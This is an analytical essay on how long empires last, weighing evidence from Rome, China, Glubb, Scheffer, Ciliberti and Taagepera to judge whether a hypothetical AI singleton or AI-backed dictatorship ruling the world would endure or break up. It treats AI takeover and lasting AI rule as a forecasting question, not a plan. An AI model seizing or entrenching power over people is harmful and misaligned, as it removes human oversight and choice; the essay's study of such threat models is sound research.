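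The height evidence has other weaknesses. Many Romans, perhaps especially richer ones, cremated their dead in the centuries when the skeletons are shortest, so the tallest people may be missing. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, but Devereaux thinks it could distort the entire dataset. Average adult height can also fall because more sickly children survive. England may not fit the pattern. The University of Oxford's *Highs and lows of an Englishman's average height over 2000 years* reports that men's average height there rose from 167 to 170 cm under Roman rule and did not begin to fall until about 600, though it had very little data for the Roman period.

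The skeletons also don't show whether the collapse was good for the people who lived through it. The good health of a man who grew tall in 600 did not help his great-great-grandparents, who had lived through decades of war. Averages for survivors leave out everyone who died early or was never born. Kemp's evidence does support the narrower claim that a powerful state can fall without ruining its subjects' health for centuries. Even this may not apply to an AI ruler. Ward-Perkins argues that Romans suffered so much because they had come to depend on distant specialists. People who got their food, power and medicine from systems run by one AI would depend on it far more than any Briton depended on a potter.

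### How long the empire lasted

Each view of what fell implies a different end date, and so a different lifespan. (There was no year 0, so the count from 27 BC to AD 476 is 27 + 476 − 1.)

| End date | What ended | Years since 27 BC |
|---|---|---|
| 476 | Rule by an emperor in Italy | 502 |
| 603 | Recorded meetings of the senate | 629 |
| 1204 | Unbroken Roman rule in Constantinople | 1,230 |
| 1453 | The restored Roman state in Constantinople | 1,479 |

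If the Roman Empire ended in 1204, the government that returned from Nicaea in 1261 was a new state. A historian who chooses 1453 instead has to accept that an empire can lose its first capital, most of its land and its original official language and still be the same empire. Historians could also treat the West as a separate state from 395, in which case it lasted only 81 years.

A forecaster might use Rome alone to estimate how long a similar state would last, assuming a constant hazard rate of one ending per Roman lifespan. If Rome ended in 476, a new state would have about a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years. An end date of 1204 would raise the chance to 44%, and 1453 would raise it to 51%. One case is too few to base a forecast on, but the estimate more than triples just by changing what counts as Rome's end.

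Ward-Perkins and Heather both believe Rome fell, but they disagree about how much the year 476 matters. In the comments on their dialogue, Ward-Perkins calls the date not particularly significant because the western emperors had lost almost all their real power long before. Heather defends the date because the last serious attempts to hold a western empire together failed between 468 and 476.

### What would have to end for a singleton to fall

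The prediction that an AI ruler would fall, as Rome did, could be about the ruler, its institutions, its territory or its values. Rome's emperors, senate and provinces disappeared at very different times, and Christianity, which the later emperors promoted, has outlasted all of them.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton partly settles whether an AI's rule has ended or only changed, because it requires a single supreme agency. If an AI ruler broke up into five independent governments, the singleton would be over, even if each government ran a copy of the same AI with the same laws and aims. A historian of Brown's school, citing Rome as a parallel, could still correctly point out that the AI ruler's laws, language and values had survived almost untouched. Heather could accept all of these facts and reply that the new states lacked the one thing that mattered, a central authority over them all,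 as he says of the kingdoms that replaced the western empire.

Which view a forecaster should follow depends on what the forecaster is worried about. Breaking up into five governments might be a great improvement if the worry is that people would have nowhere to escape to, but it might change very little if the worry is that bad values would last forever.

A forecast also needs to distinguish real power from formal power. Odoacer ruled Italy while professing loyalty to an emperor in Constantinople who could hardly give him orders. Similarly, an AI ruler might keep its title after regional systems stopped obeying it, or a human government might remain in office for centuries while AI systems made all the decisions. In either case, someone watching only the titles would miss the end of the old regime.

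Predicting that a ruler's institutions will survive raises a similar problem, because an institution can keep its name while its purpose changes. In the second part of his dialogue with Ward-Perkins, Heather argues that the Church had built its lines of authority around the Roman state and survived the state's end as a different kind of organisation. He thinks the powerful popes of the Middle Ages could never have emerged under strong western emperors. Elite education changed too, since fewer people studied elaborate Latin once the civil service jobs that required it were gone. Error correction might likewise preserve an AI ruler's constitution word for word while successors used it for something its founders would have hated.

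## Which empires are counted and which are left out

Even if historians agree on what it means for an empire to fall, they still have to decide which empires to study, and that choice can determine what they find. A forecaster who studies only Rome, the Aztec empire and the Third Reich, all of which ended, will find that empires end and will probably blame whatever the three had in common.

### Studying only the empires that fell

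Choosing cases because they ended in the way one wants to explain is a mistake that political scientists call selection on the outcome. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains the problem with seven imaginary countries. Countries A and B grew fast, and C to G grew slowly. A researcher who studies only A and B can find out what they share, but not whether C to G share it too. If they do, it can't explain why A and B grew faster.

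Geddes then tested a real theory, that controlling workers helped poor countries grow. Many scholars had reached this conclusion by studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies had all grown very fast while their governments kept unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where the government banned or completely controlled unions, or violence against workers was very severe. She compared these scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982.

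Among East Asian countries alone, labor repression seemed to account for 56% of the differences in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for about 7%, and the more repressive countries grew very slightly slower. Geddes didn't claim to have disproved the theory, since a better test would allow for other influences on growth. But the earlier scholars hadn't looked at the many slow-growing countries that had also repressed their workers.

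Many explanations of imperial decline blame something that long-lived empires also experienced. Disputed successions troubled Rome, for example, but that does not show that they destroy empires. Ottoman princes also fought each other for the throne, and for generations new sultans had their brothers killed, yet the dynasty lasted about six centuries.

A historian who compares Rome in the second century with Rome in the fifth avoids this mistake, because the comparison includes both a success and a failure within one empire. In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), David Collier and James Mahoney warn that misunderstandings about the outcome under study sometimes hold up debates about selection bias. Geddes also thinks that studies of a few chosen cases are very good at suggesting causes but can't test them.

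The choice of end date can mislead in a similar way. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two unusually low years, and suggested that Chileans were learning to control it. Geddes extended his figures to 1972 and found no sign that they had. A Roman looking back from AD 117, when the empire was at its largest, could have made the same mistake by concluding that conquest would continue.

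### Empires that left no record

Survivorship bias comes from studying only the cases that lasted long enough, or mattered enough, to leave a record. Even large societies can drop out of written history. *Rome and Pre-colonial World History* (Bang 2025) describes how modern scholars used inscriptions to recover the outlines of the Mauryan Empire, which ruled much of India in the third century BC. Archaeologists also had to rediscover the Bronze Age cities of the Indus valley and many Maya cities. If societies this large could be forgotten, a kingdom that conquered its neighbours and broke up ten years later could easily have been lost for good.

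Ciliberti's list of 168 empires probably leaves out many short-lived ancient ones, which would make the average lifespan too long. The list covers five thousand years, but of the four empires that Ciliberti names as the shortest-lived, only Queen Zenobia's kingdom of Palmyra is ancient. The other three, Nazi Germany and two empires in Mexico and Korea, belong to the last two centuries. It's more likely that short-lived ancient empires left too little evidence to be listed than that short-lived empires are mostly modern.

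The same bias could affect a forecast about AI. Someone who estimated how long an AI-backed dictatorship would last by looking at famous dictatorships would leave out the attempted takeovers that failed within days.

### Empires that have not ended

People who say that every empire has fallen often reserve the word "empire" for states that are gone. A Roman who did the same in AD 300 would have left out Rome, the largest empire he knew.

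The historian Walter Scheidel says in the outline of his book *Escape from Rome* (2019) that every empire disintegrated at some point, except those that "eventually morph into nation states". This may be true, but the exception leaves out many of the empires that could count as survivors. For example, the People's Republic of China governs most of the land that the last emperors governed. If we call it a nation state, it is no longer a counterexample to the rule that empires fall.

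Statisticians usually keep unfinished cases in the data and record how long they have lasted so far. For empires, this requires deciding which states count as empires before checking whether they still exist. A forecaster who does this could still find that nearly all empires end, but the definition of "empire" would not have guaranteed that result.

### Glubb's 250 years

John Glubb, a British officer who had commanded Jordan's Arab Legion, famously claimed that empires have a natural lifespan. *The Fate of Empires and Search for Survival* (Glubb, 1976) lists eleven great powers, from Assyria to Britain, that lasted between 207 and 267 years. Glubb took 250 years, or about ten human generations, as typical, though his own figures average 238.

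Glubb gave the Assyrian and British empires almost the same lifespan, although the Assyrians marched on foot and the British had railways and ocean-going ships. He inferred that transport and weapons do not affect how long empires last, and he criticised people who thought the jet age had nothing to learn from old empires. Someone could easily make the same argument about AI today.

Glubb's figures depend heavily on his choice of dates, which he admits are "largely arbitrary". He counts the Roman Republic and the Roman Empire as two powers, and ends the second in AD 180 with the death of Marcus Aurelius. He says the empire survived "nominally for more than a century" after that, but even the western half lasted another 296 years. He ends the Ottoman Empire in 1570, but Bang notes that the Ottomans built the Blue Mosque in Constantinople between 1609 and 1617, and their empire lasted until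 1922. Glubb also leaves out Nebuchadnezzar's Babylonian Empire, which he says lasted only about 74 years and did not live out its full span.

If we count Rome once, from Glubb's starting date of 260 BC to AD 476, extend the Ottoman Empire to 1922, and add Babylon, the list still has eleven empires. Their average lifespan rises only to 304 years, but individual lifespans now range from 74 to 735 years, so the regularity that Glubb wanted to explain disappears. Ciliberti's much larger list has a similar average of 298 years. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures spread, is 310 years, compared with about 18 for Glubb's original list.

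His choice of empires is also odd by his own standards. He defines an empire as a great power and says the eastern Roman and Persian Empires were the two superpowers that divided the world in AD 600, but he lists neither. The only Persian Empire on his list is the earlier one of Cyrus, which fell in 330 BC. He leaves out Arab rule in Spain, though he mentions that Arabs ruled most of the country for 780 years. He also leaves out China, though he urges historians to study the whole human race.

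If every empire lasted exactly 250 years because ten human generations had passed, we could still infer little about how long an AI would rule, since a machine that didn't age would have no generations.

### Forty-six polities and eight cycles

More systematic studies also involve choices like these. *The Imperial Curve of Large Polities* (2017) covers 46 societies considered "most important for our purposes". It describes the selection as intuitive, made from societies whose size could be reconstructed more or less reliably at different dates. This favours large states with good records. Only one of the 46, the Inca Empire, is from the Americas.

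The researchers arranged each society's territorial sizes at different dates from smallest to largest and plotted them to see whether the shape of the curve reflected how complex the society was. The curves for Rome, Carthage, the Ottomans and the Incas, which they describe as having decayed irreversibly, all turned steeply upward among the largest sizes. The curve for China, which they say kept its integrity, did not. Yet the article opens by calling it obvious that every empire is bound to disintegrate.

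The comparison depends on counting China as one society throughout its history. In Ciliberti's data, each Chinese dynasty is a separate empire, but Rome and Byzantium are one, while the 2017 study separates Rome from Byzantium. China is therefore a single survivor in the 2017 study and a series of failed empires in Ciliberti's data. Both choices are defensible, but a forecaster who takes the average lifespan from one study and the list of survivors from the other will mix two definitions of an empire.

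Turchin and Nefedov's *Secular Cycles*, which Hanson relies on in *Will World Government Rot?*, examines eight cycles, two each from England, France, Rome and Russia. In each cycle, roughly, the population outgrows its food supply, wages fall, and the elite becomes too large for the available wealth and offices. The state runs short of money and civil conflict follows. Once the population and the elite shrink, growth can resume.

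States usually outlasted these cycles, so a cycle's length is not a state's lifespan. The Wars of the Roses ended the first English cycle, and England carried on under the Tudors. Rome's first cycle ended with the civil wars that brought Augustus to power, and its second with the crisis of the third century, which the empire survived. The state disappeared only in the last of the eight cycles, which ended with the Russian Revolution and civil war, and the Soviet Union soon ruled most of its territory.

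The choice of cases also excludes states destroyed by their first crisis, since every country in *Secular Cycles* had to survive at least one crisis to supply a second cycle. The book is therefore good evidence that large states go through repeated crises, but not that such crises usually destroy them. An AI ruler that went through similar cycles might have a terrible century and then recover.

### Whether "empire" names one kind of thing

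The medieval historian Susan Reynolds doubted that empires have enough in common to support general lessons. As Ciliberti summarises her 2006 argument, the Roman, British and Mongol empires share few meaningful characteristics, so calling them all empires encourages false analogies. Many premodern empires ruled through allies and client states and didn't control their territory in the way the word "empire" suggests. Reynolds wanted historians to compare particular institutions and relationships instead.

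Peter Fibiger Bang and his fellow editors of a two-volume history of empires (2021) also reject any single fixed definition of "empire". But they still use the word flexibly, to compare large, diverse, hierarchical states in which some groups have much more power than others.

This compromise is reasonable for historians, who can explain the differences as they go, but less helpful to a forecaster who needs to count empires. Glubb's empires are superpowers. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, uses "mega-empire" for a state with at least a million square kilometres of territory. Ciliberti requires one ruling polity with at least one subordinate, which includes the Republic of Venice. Venice lasted just over a thousand years, making it one of the five longest-lived empires in his data, but it was far too small for Turchin's definition.

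Ciliberti's definition also excludes federations of equal members. An AI that governed every region of the Earth on equal terms would be a singleton but not, by this definition, an empire. Reynolds's advice seems better here. A forecaster worried about disputed successions should look at how different states handled them, including kingdoms and republics that nobody calls empires.

### Why China reunited and Europe did not

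Two thousand years ago, Rome and Han China governed opposite ends of Eurasia in fairly similar ways. Both used taxes to pay for professional officials and standing armies, and both later broke up. The Sui dynasty reunited China in the sixth century, and later dynasties did so again after further divisions, but nobody rebuilt anything like the Roman Empire in Europe.

Rome is a risky guide to what happens after an empire collapses, because someone who knows only Rome might conclude that fallen empires do not return. In *Escape from Rome*, a short piece about his book, Scheidel (2020) writes that elsewhere large empires "continued to rise and fall and rise again". Bang similarly points out that Rome looks like an anomaly in European history but not in world history.

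Scheidel thinks historians have spent too much effort on why Rome fell, since empires generally fall, and should ask why nothing like it returned. The Roman Empire ruled more than 80% of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20%.

Scheidel uses counterfactuals, or "what if" questions, to find out whether this was an accident. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, explains Scheidel's two rules. Scheidel changes as little of real history as possible, and he doesn't let an important argument depend on the knock-on effects of the change. So he may ask whether a different result in one battle could have created an empire, but he can't add a long chain of lucky events afterward.

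Scheidel applies this test to seven periods, from Justinian's reconquests in the sixth century to Napoleon's wars in the nineteenth. Justinian lacked the soldiers to hold western Europe and soon faced plague and new invasions. Mongol armies needed about ten horses for every man, and Koyama doubts they could have fed that many horses in central or western Europe. When the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each grew too strong, other powers joined forces against them. Scheidel also considers the Arab conquests, Charlemagne's Franks and the medieval German emperors. He concludes that no small change would have produced a second Rome in any of these periods.

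Scheidel also tested whether Rome's rise could have been stopped. Alexander the Great might have done it by marching west in the fourth century BC, but Scheidel finds few good opportunities after that. Koyama estimates that the Republic had about 5% of its population under arms in 225 BC, while most farming societies managed less than 1%. Rome could replace the armies it lost, which its rivals couldn't do for long.

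Much of Scheidel's explanation for China concerns the steppe, the grassland that stretches from Manchuria to eastern Europe. Chinese farmers needed a large state to defend themselves against its nomads, who were superb mounted archers. Turchin, whose research Scheidel draws on, says that all but one of China's unifications began in the north or northwest, near the steppe. Western Europe was mostly out of the nomads' reach. Scheidel adds that Chinese dynasties could restore the land tax after each collapse, while Rome's tax system gradually disappeared in the West and the Church became a separate centre of power.

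### What Scheidel's critics answer

Turchin accepts the main argument but thinks people exaggerate the contrast between Europe and China. Charlemagne, Napoleon and Hitler each united large parts of Europe, though the last two did so only briefly, and China was divided for most of the three centuries before the Sui. He also rejects the popular idea, which Scheidel partly accepts, that mountains and coastlines kept Europe divided. About a third of China is above 1,000 metres, compared with 6% of Europe, and the Mediterranean helped Rome move its armies and grain. In a computer model of the terrain theory, only one of 49 centres of Chinese unification was near Xi'an, the most common centre in reality.

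Other critics object to Scheidel's ban on knock-on effects. If an Arab army had defeated the Frankish leader Charles Martel in the eighth century, the defeat alone would not have created a Muslim empire across Europe, but it might have started a series of events that did. Koyama replies that unlikely things do happen, and that Scheidel only has to show that the chance of a new empire was low and falling, which Koyama thinks he does.

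This only partly answers the objection. When a small event has a large effect, it is usually through its consequences, so a method that ignores most of them will tend to make history look harder to change than it was. Scheidel's conclusion is strongest for the later periods, when several states were powerful enough to combine against any would-be conqueror.

Koyama also objects that Scheidel tests only European history this rigorously. Nobody has ruled out in the same detail that small changes could have left China permanently divided. If they could have, China's reunifications might owe more to luck than the comparison suggests.

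Turchin thinks researchers should base counterfactuals on explicit mathematical models, and Bennett, in *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories*, calls computers indispensable for such questions. But a model's results depend on its assumptions. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that railways had added little to American growth. Koyama notes that later researchers relaxed one of Fogel's assumptions about markets and found that railways had mattered much more.

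Scheidel's further claim that Europe's division made modern economic growth possible is more controversial. Jacobin's reviewer admired his scholarship but found this argument unconvincing (*The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West*, 2021). A forecaster can accept his account of why Europe stayed divided without accepting the economic claim.

If Scheidel and Turchin are right about the steppe, dangerous outsiders helped hold China together and gave it a reason to reunite. Writers on AI usually treat outsiders only as a threat to a ruler's survival. A singleton would have no outsiders, so it would be safe from invasion but would lack an enemy that made unity worthwhile. If it broke up, the pieces might stay apart, as Rome's did in Europe, unless one of them was strong enough to conquer the rest.

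### The examples in the AI debate

Writers on both sides of the debate about AI rule support their arguments with a few well-known cases. The table lists the main ones beside cases those writers leave out.

| Case cited | Lesson drawn | Case left out | How the lesson changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Reich, 12 years | Foreign armies end regimes (Forethought) | Qin China, about 15 years | A new empire can fall to rebels at home |
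| Aztec empire, about a century | Foreign invaders destroy states (Forethought) | China under the Mongols and Manchus | Conquerors may keep an empire running |
| Soviet Union | Richer foreigners weaken belief in a regime (Forethought) | North Korea | A regime can survive for decades beside a richer neighbour |
| Isolated Japan | Contact with outsiders forces change (Forethought) | Korea, 1866 to 1876 | A state can fight off outsiders and stay closed for a time |
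| Bands, chiefdoms, city-states, nation states | Political units keep growing (Bostrom) | Europe after Rome, and the end of colonial rule | Growth can stop for 1,500 years or go into reverse |
| Ten civilisations, including Han China | Civilisations decline (Hanson) | Sui and Tang China | A fallen empire can return |

The Qin dynasty is the most important omission. By 221 BC the Qin had conquered all the rival Chinese states, which makes them a better model for a new world ruler than Hitler, who never defeated his main enemies. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, conscripts rebelled the next year, and the dynasty soon collapsed. The Han reunited most of the country within a few years.

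*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues for Forethought, could reply that an AI ruler would not die or need conscripts. That is a fair reply, but getting rid of foreign rivals did not save the Qin, so the case for a lasting AI ruler has to rest mainly on machines that stay loyal rather than on the absence of rivals.

Geddes's work gives another reason for caution about the Soviet and Japanese examples. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign pressure helps to start revolutions. Geddes checked this against Latin American countries with the social conditions that Skocpol thought necessary. She found seven cases where a country lost a war, and was invaded or lost territory, but had no revolution within twenty years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without such a defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution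 in 1952, fitted the theory. Foreign pressure may well have mattered in the Soviet Union and Japan, but we can't estimate from those two cases how often it changes a regime.

The trend towards larger states looks different depending on the period. Bang notes that the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 151 in 1978, largely because colonial empires broke up. This short interruption in a trend of several thousand years doesn't refute Bostrom, but it shows that the trend can reverse within one lifetime, the period that matters most to people who expect advanced AI soon.

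The right-hand columns of the table have their own bias, because their cases were chosen to challenge the usual lessons. North Korea can refute the claim that richer neighbours always bring down a closed regime, but it can't show how often such regimes survive. Finding that out would require listing every closed regime with richer neighbours, including those still in power, and counting how many fell.

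Omitting empires weakens some arguments more than others. Finnveden and colleagues draw only a modest conclusion from their examples, and a few well-chosen cases can support it. Anyone who predicts that an AI ruler will fall because empires always have is making a claim about all empires, and needs a list compiled without regard to how each one ended.

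## What the numbers on imperial lifespans and sizes show

Several researchers have measured the lifespans of many past states to find out whether states weaken with age. Samuel Arbesman and Stefano Ciliberti found no sign that they do. Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who used more states, found that a state's risk of ending rises for about its first two centuries. Others have measured territory instead, and some of them used the results to forecast a single world state.

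### Lifespans that show no ageing

In 2011 Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 220 years, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. In this distribution, the chance that an empire lasts at least *t* years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean lifespan. With Arbesman's mean, a new empire has about a 26% chance of reaching 300 years and a 1% chance of reaching 1,000. With Ciliberti's mean of 298 years, the chance of reaching 300 rises to 37%.

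*A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (2018) notes that the exponential is the only memoryless distribution. Under this distribution, for example, the chance of lasting 500 years equals the chance of lasting 300 multiplied by the chance of lasting 200.

The overall risk that a reign will end can stay constant even if the individual risks change as the ruler ages. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg's *Here today, gone tomorrow* found that Chinese emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate from 221 BC to 1911, with a half-life of ten years. An emperor who had ruled for 20 years therefore had about a 50% chance of ruling for another ten, the same as a newly crowned one. The older emperor was more likely to die of natural causes, so some other risk must have been lower. Perhaps he had already dealt with his rivals, or perhaps the weakest emperors had already lost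 their thrones.

Ciliberti checked Arbesman's result with a list of 168 empires, about four times as long as Arbesman's. Half of the 168 lasted at least 210 years, and an exponential distribution with the same mean predicts 207. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a theoretical curve, gave a p-value of 0.71. This means that if imperial lifespans were exponential, about 71% of random samples would fit the curve no better than his did.

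The data are consistent with the exponential distribution but don't prove it, as Ciliberti points out in a footnote. He also estimated the curve's mean from the same 168 empires, which makes the fit look a little better than it is. Correcting for this would probably not change the conclusion.

Surviving for centuries makes an empire no safer. Ciliberti's explanation is that empires compete with neighbours who are also adapting, so an old empire has to keep improving just to maintain its position. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. The explanation is plausible, but lifespans alone can't confirm it, since a constant risk of natural disaster would produce the same curve.

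Ciliberti also estimated how large each empire was over its life by counting the modern countries it covered. On average, empires grew for the first 80% of their lives and then shrank a little. Those that lasted less than three centuries usually stayed at their largest size until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank first. He infers that large empires usually end because of rare outside events such as massive invasions or climate crises, but he bases this on the shape of an average curve, not on studies of how particular empires fell. Someone living in an empire at its largest size can't tell whether it belongs to the shorter-lived or longer-lived group, because that depends on when it will end.

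### States that become riskier with age

Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They used survival analysis, which covers methods for studying how the risk of death or mechanical failure changes with age. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

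Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes how researchers built MOROS, a database of 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800. The researchers repeated their analysis on 291 polities in Seshat, a database that archaeologists have built up over many years, and found a similar pattern. This second analysis is a useful check on errors in either database, but it would not reveal a bias that affects both.

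A state's risk of ending rises at first and then levels off, which allows "some to persist for millennia", according to the summary of *The vulnerability of aging states*. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles about every six or seven years, which is why hardly anyone lives much beyond 100. If the risk for states does level off, a state that has lasted 200 years is more likely to end in a given year than a new one, but no more likely than one that has lasted 800.

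Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from most people for the benefit of a few, but their analysis of lifespans can't distinguish between them. Even if the risk does rise for two centuries, that would fit Kemp's theory of elites and Tainter's theory of complexity about equally well.

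The Pueblo societies, maize farmers in what is now the south-western United States, provide some separate evidence of ageing. They went through crises that ended around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, about two centuries apart on average. According to Resilience, they recovered more slowly each time. Many complex systems recover more slowly from disturbances when they are close to a breakdown, so we would expect this pattern if these societies were losing resilience. Missing states can't distort this kind of evidence, but it comes from a single region.

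Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that Chinese dynasties of the past two millennia had an upper limit of around 300 years. A memoryless distribution has no upper limit, so Chinese dynasties may have become more likely to end as they aged, even if individual reigns did not.

### Why the studies disagree

If state lifespans follow an exponential distribution, more states will end in their first 50 years than in any later 50-year period. Scheffer's databases have far fewer early endings than this distribution predicts, while Ciliberti's list has about the predicted number. The disagreement is therefore mostly about young states.

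One reason might be that the researchers count different things. Ciliberti's list comes from a database that economists made to study how empires affected trade. It includes modern empires, and every entry has to rule at least one subordinate polity. Scheffer and colleagues include any premodern organisation that enforced rules over a territory and its people. They count many kinds of ending, from the arrival of a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population, and these may become more likely at very different ages.

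Lifespan figures also depend on where one state is taken to end and the next to begin. Ciliberti joins Rome to Byzantium, which gives one very long lifespan, while splitting China into dynasties gives many lifespans of under about 300 years. He doubts that such choices affect his results much. With 168 empires in his data, he is probably right about any single one, but applying a different rule to all of them could matter more. Scheffer's team gave ranges for uncertain dates, such as the end of Byzantium.

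A subtler problem is that a group's average risk can change even if no member's risk does. Suppose 100 fragile states each have a 1% chance of ending every year, and 100 sturdy states each have a 0.2% chance. The average risk starts at 0.6%. After 200 years, about 13 fragile states and 67 sturdy ones remain. The average risk has fallen to about 0.33% because most of the fragile states have ended, even though no state has become safer.

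This sorting could hide real ageing. If every state became more likely to fail as it aged, while the most fragile states dropped out early, the two effects could cancel and the lifespans would look memoryless. Sorting could also help explain why the risk in Scheffer's data levels off after 200 years. We therefore can't infer from either study's curve whether the risk to any particular state rises, falls or stays the same.

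### How missing states can imitate ageing

Survivorship bias, the error of studying only cases that left a record, could produce Scheffer's result without any ageing. In an imaginary world, every state has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, however old it is, and historians are more likely to know about states that lasted longer. The chance that they recorded a state that ended at age *t* is 1 − e^(−0.02t), so they know about 63% of the states that ended at age 50 and 98% of those that ended at 200.

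Suppose the historians estimate the yearly risk of ending at age 50 by dividing the number of recorded states that ended at that age by the number of recorded states still standing. About 93% of the states still standing eventually entered the record, because most of them ended much later, but only 63% of the states that ended at 50 did. The apparent risk is therefore 0.5% × 63/93, or about 0.34%. At age t, it is 0.005 × (1 − e^(−0.02t)) / (1 − 0.2e^(−0.02t)).

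| Age in years | True yearly risk | Chance that a state ending at this age enters the record | Apparent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 63% | 0.34% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 86% | 0.44% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 98% | 0.49% |

The apparent risk rises for about two centuries and then levels off, as in Scheffer's data, even though the true risk in this world doesn't rise with a state's age. The historians have missed only a fifth of all states. The average lifespan in their records is 240 years instead of the true 200, which is not a huge error, but they badly underestimate the share of states that ended within 50 years, which is 10% in the records and 22% in reality. A forecaster who used these records to estimate the danger to a new regime would underestimate it by more than half.

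The physicist Tobias Wand tried a model of this kind on the real data in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (2024). The model assumes that the risk is constant and that a state's chance of entering the record rises with its lifespan, using the same type of formula as above. Wand compared it with Scheffer's model of rising risk using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for how well a model fits, on which lower is better. Scheffer's model scored better by only about 1.1 for MOROS, which Wand considers negligible, and by somewhat more for Seshat.

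Wand gives several reasons why short-lived states might be missing. They may have left too few remains for archaeologists to find. Historians may also have classified them as uprisings or revolutionary periods instead of states, as they might with the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. And researchers mostly sampled Seshat at 100-year intervals, so a state that lasted from 1510 to 1590 could fall between two samples unless somebody deliberately added it.

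Wand reports that Scheffer and colleagues listed some problematic sources and polities, and acknowledged that their selection "does pose a bias against areas with less well documented states". But a bias against poorly documented areas differs from a bias against short-lived states. If historians knew nothing about a whole region, they would miss its old and young states alike, and the lifespans in the remaining data might still be representative. Missing states create a false appearance of ageing only when short-lived states are more likely to be missing than long-lived ones. Wand presents his model as a first attempt at dealing with this problem, and says it isn't meant to refute Scheffer's findings.

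The illustration above is also not an estimate. Its most common recorded lifespan is about 80 years, whereas Wand puts the peak in the real databases at around 200. For the peak to come that late without a much longer average lifespan, historians would have to have missed far more than a fifth of all states. That's possible for the ancient world, but it is a much bolder assumption. Real ageing and missing states may both have contributed to the late peak.

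Better records of young states would help settle the question. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African polities, found that in some countries the risk of political change was high at first, then fell, and eventually rose again. For the early years, this is the opposite of Scheffer's pattern. It suggests that complete records of new regimes can reveal them to be very fragile, but premodern states may have behaved differently.

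### How long large polities kept their territory

The political scientist Rein Taagepera began measuring the territory of empires long before anyone tested whether empires aged. He traced borders in historical atlases with a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside an outline. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), he expected errors of about 10%. When it was unclear whether a state had broken up, he chose the interpretation that made it larger or longer-lasting.

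Taagepera measured a polity's duration as the time it spent above half of its largest stable size. This sensibly avoids arguments over exactly when a state ended if it had already lost most of its land, but it gives much shorter figures than counting from foundation to abolition. Taagepera's figure for the Ottoman state, which lasted about six centuries, is 390 years.

In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) found a median duration of 130 years for 78 large polities that had run their full course. Only 16 lasted 300 years or more. He found no trend towards longer or shorter durations over 5,000 years, even though the largest polities became much larger.

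This is much better evidence than Glubb's list for the claim that new technology doesn't make empires last longer. Writing, cavalry, gunpowder and the telegraph helped rulers control more land, but apparently not for more time. But if historians have lost more of the short-lived polities from 2000 BC than from 1800, ancient durations look longer than they were, and real durations may have increased. The median also leaves out polities that still exist, so Russia isn't among the 78, although by 1995 it had already spent 330 years above half its largest size.

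Taagepera also found that polities that expanded slowly tended to last longer. He measured expansion by the time a polity took to grow from 20% to 80% of its largest stable size, which he called the rise time. The average duration was roughly 25 times the square root of the rise time. A polity that took 25 years to rise would last about 125 years, and one that took 100 years would last about 250.

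He used this to estimate how long Russia might keep at least half its territory. Russia's rise took 235 years, the longest in his data, so the formula gives it about 385 years from 1665, or until around 2050. But he stressed that half of large polities last longer than the formula suggests, and that the connection between rise time and duration is weak. He also distrusted most rise times of 20 years or less, because some were probably underestimates and others belonged to polities that had taken over an existing state. By this formula, an AI system that conquered the world in one year would last 25 years, but the data hardly support applying it to such a fast rise.

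### How Taagepera counts the world's polities

Taagepera's other main finding concerns the number of polities. A simple count treats Luxembourg and China as equals, so he used what he calls the effective number, which gives large polities more weight:

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

Here A is the total area and Aᵢ is the area of each polity. One of his examples has four polities with 45, 29, 21 and 5% of the land. The squares of these percentages are 2,025, 841, 441 and 25, which add up to 3,332. Dividing 100² by 3,332 gives an effective number of 3.0, because the smallest polity hardly counts. A world with one polity has an effective number of 1.

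The measure usefully lets researchers ignore small polities they know little about. But very different worlds can have the same effective number. Three polities of nearly equal size give 3.0, and so do seven polities if the largest has 53% of the land and the next has 17%. This difference is very important to anyone worried about a singleton.

Taagepera estimates that before the first Egyptian states formed, the effective number may have been as high as a million. He assumed that each group controlled about 100 square kilometres, and he says the true number could have been ten times lower. By 1925, when the British Empire was near its greatest extent, the effective number had dropped to 9. By 1995, after decolonisation and the breakup of the Soviet Union, it had risen to 24.

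Taagepera fitted an exponential curve to the whole period. If the decline continued at the same average rate, the effective number would reach 1 around the year 3800. Using population instead of land gives about 4300, and a combined model gives 3982. The actual figures have been up to ten times higher or lower than the curve. Allowing for this, he thought it highly unlikely that a world state would form before about 2600, even briefly.

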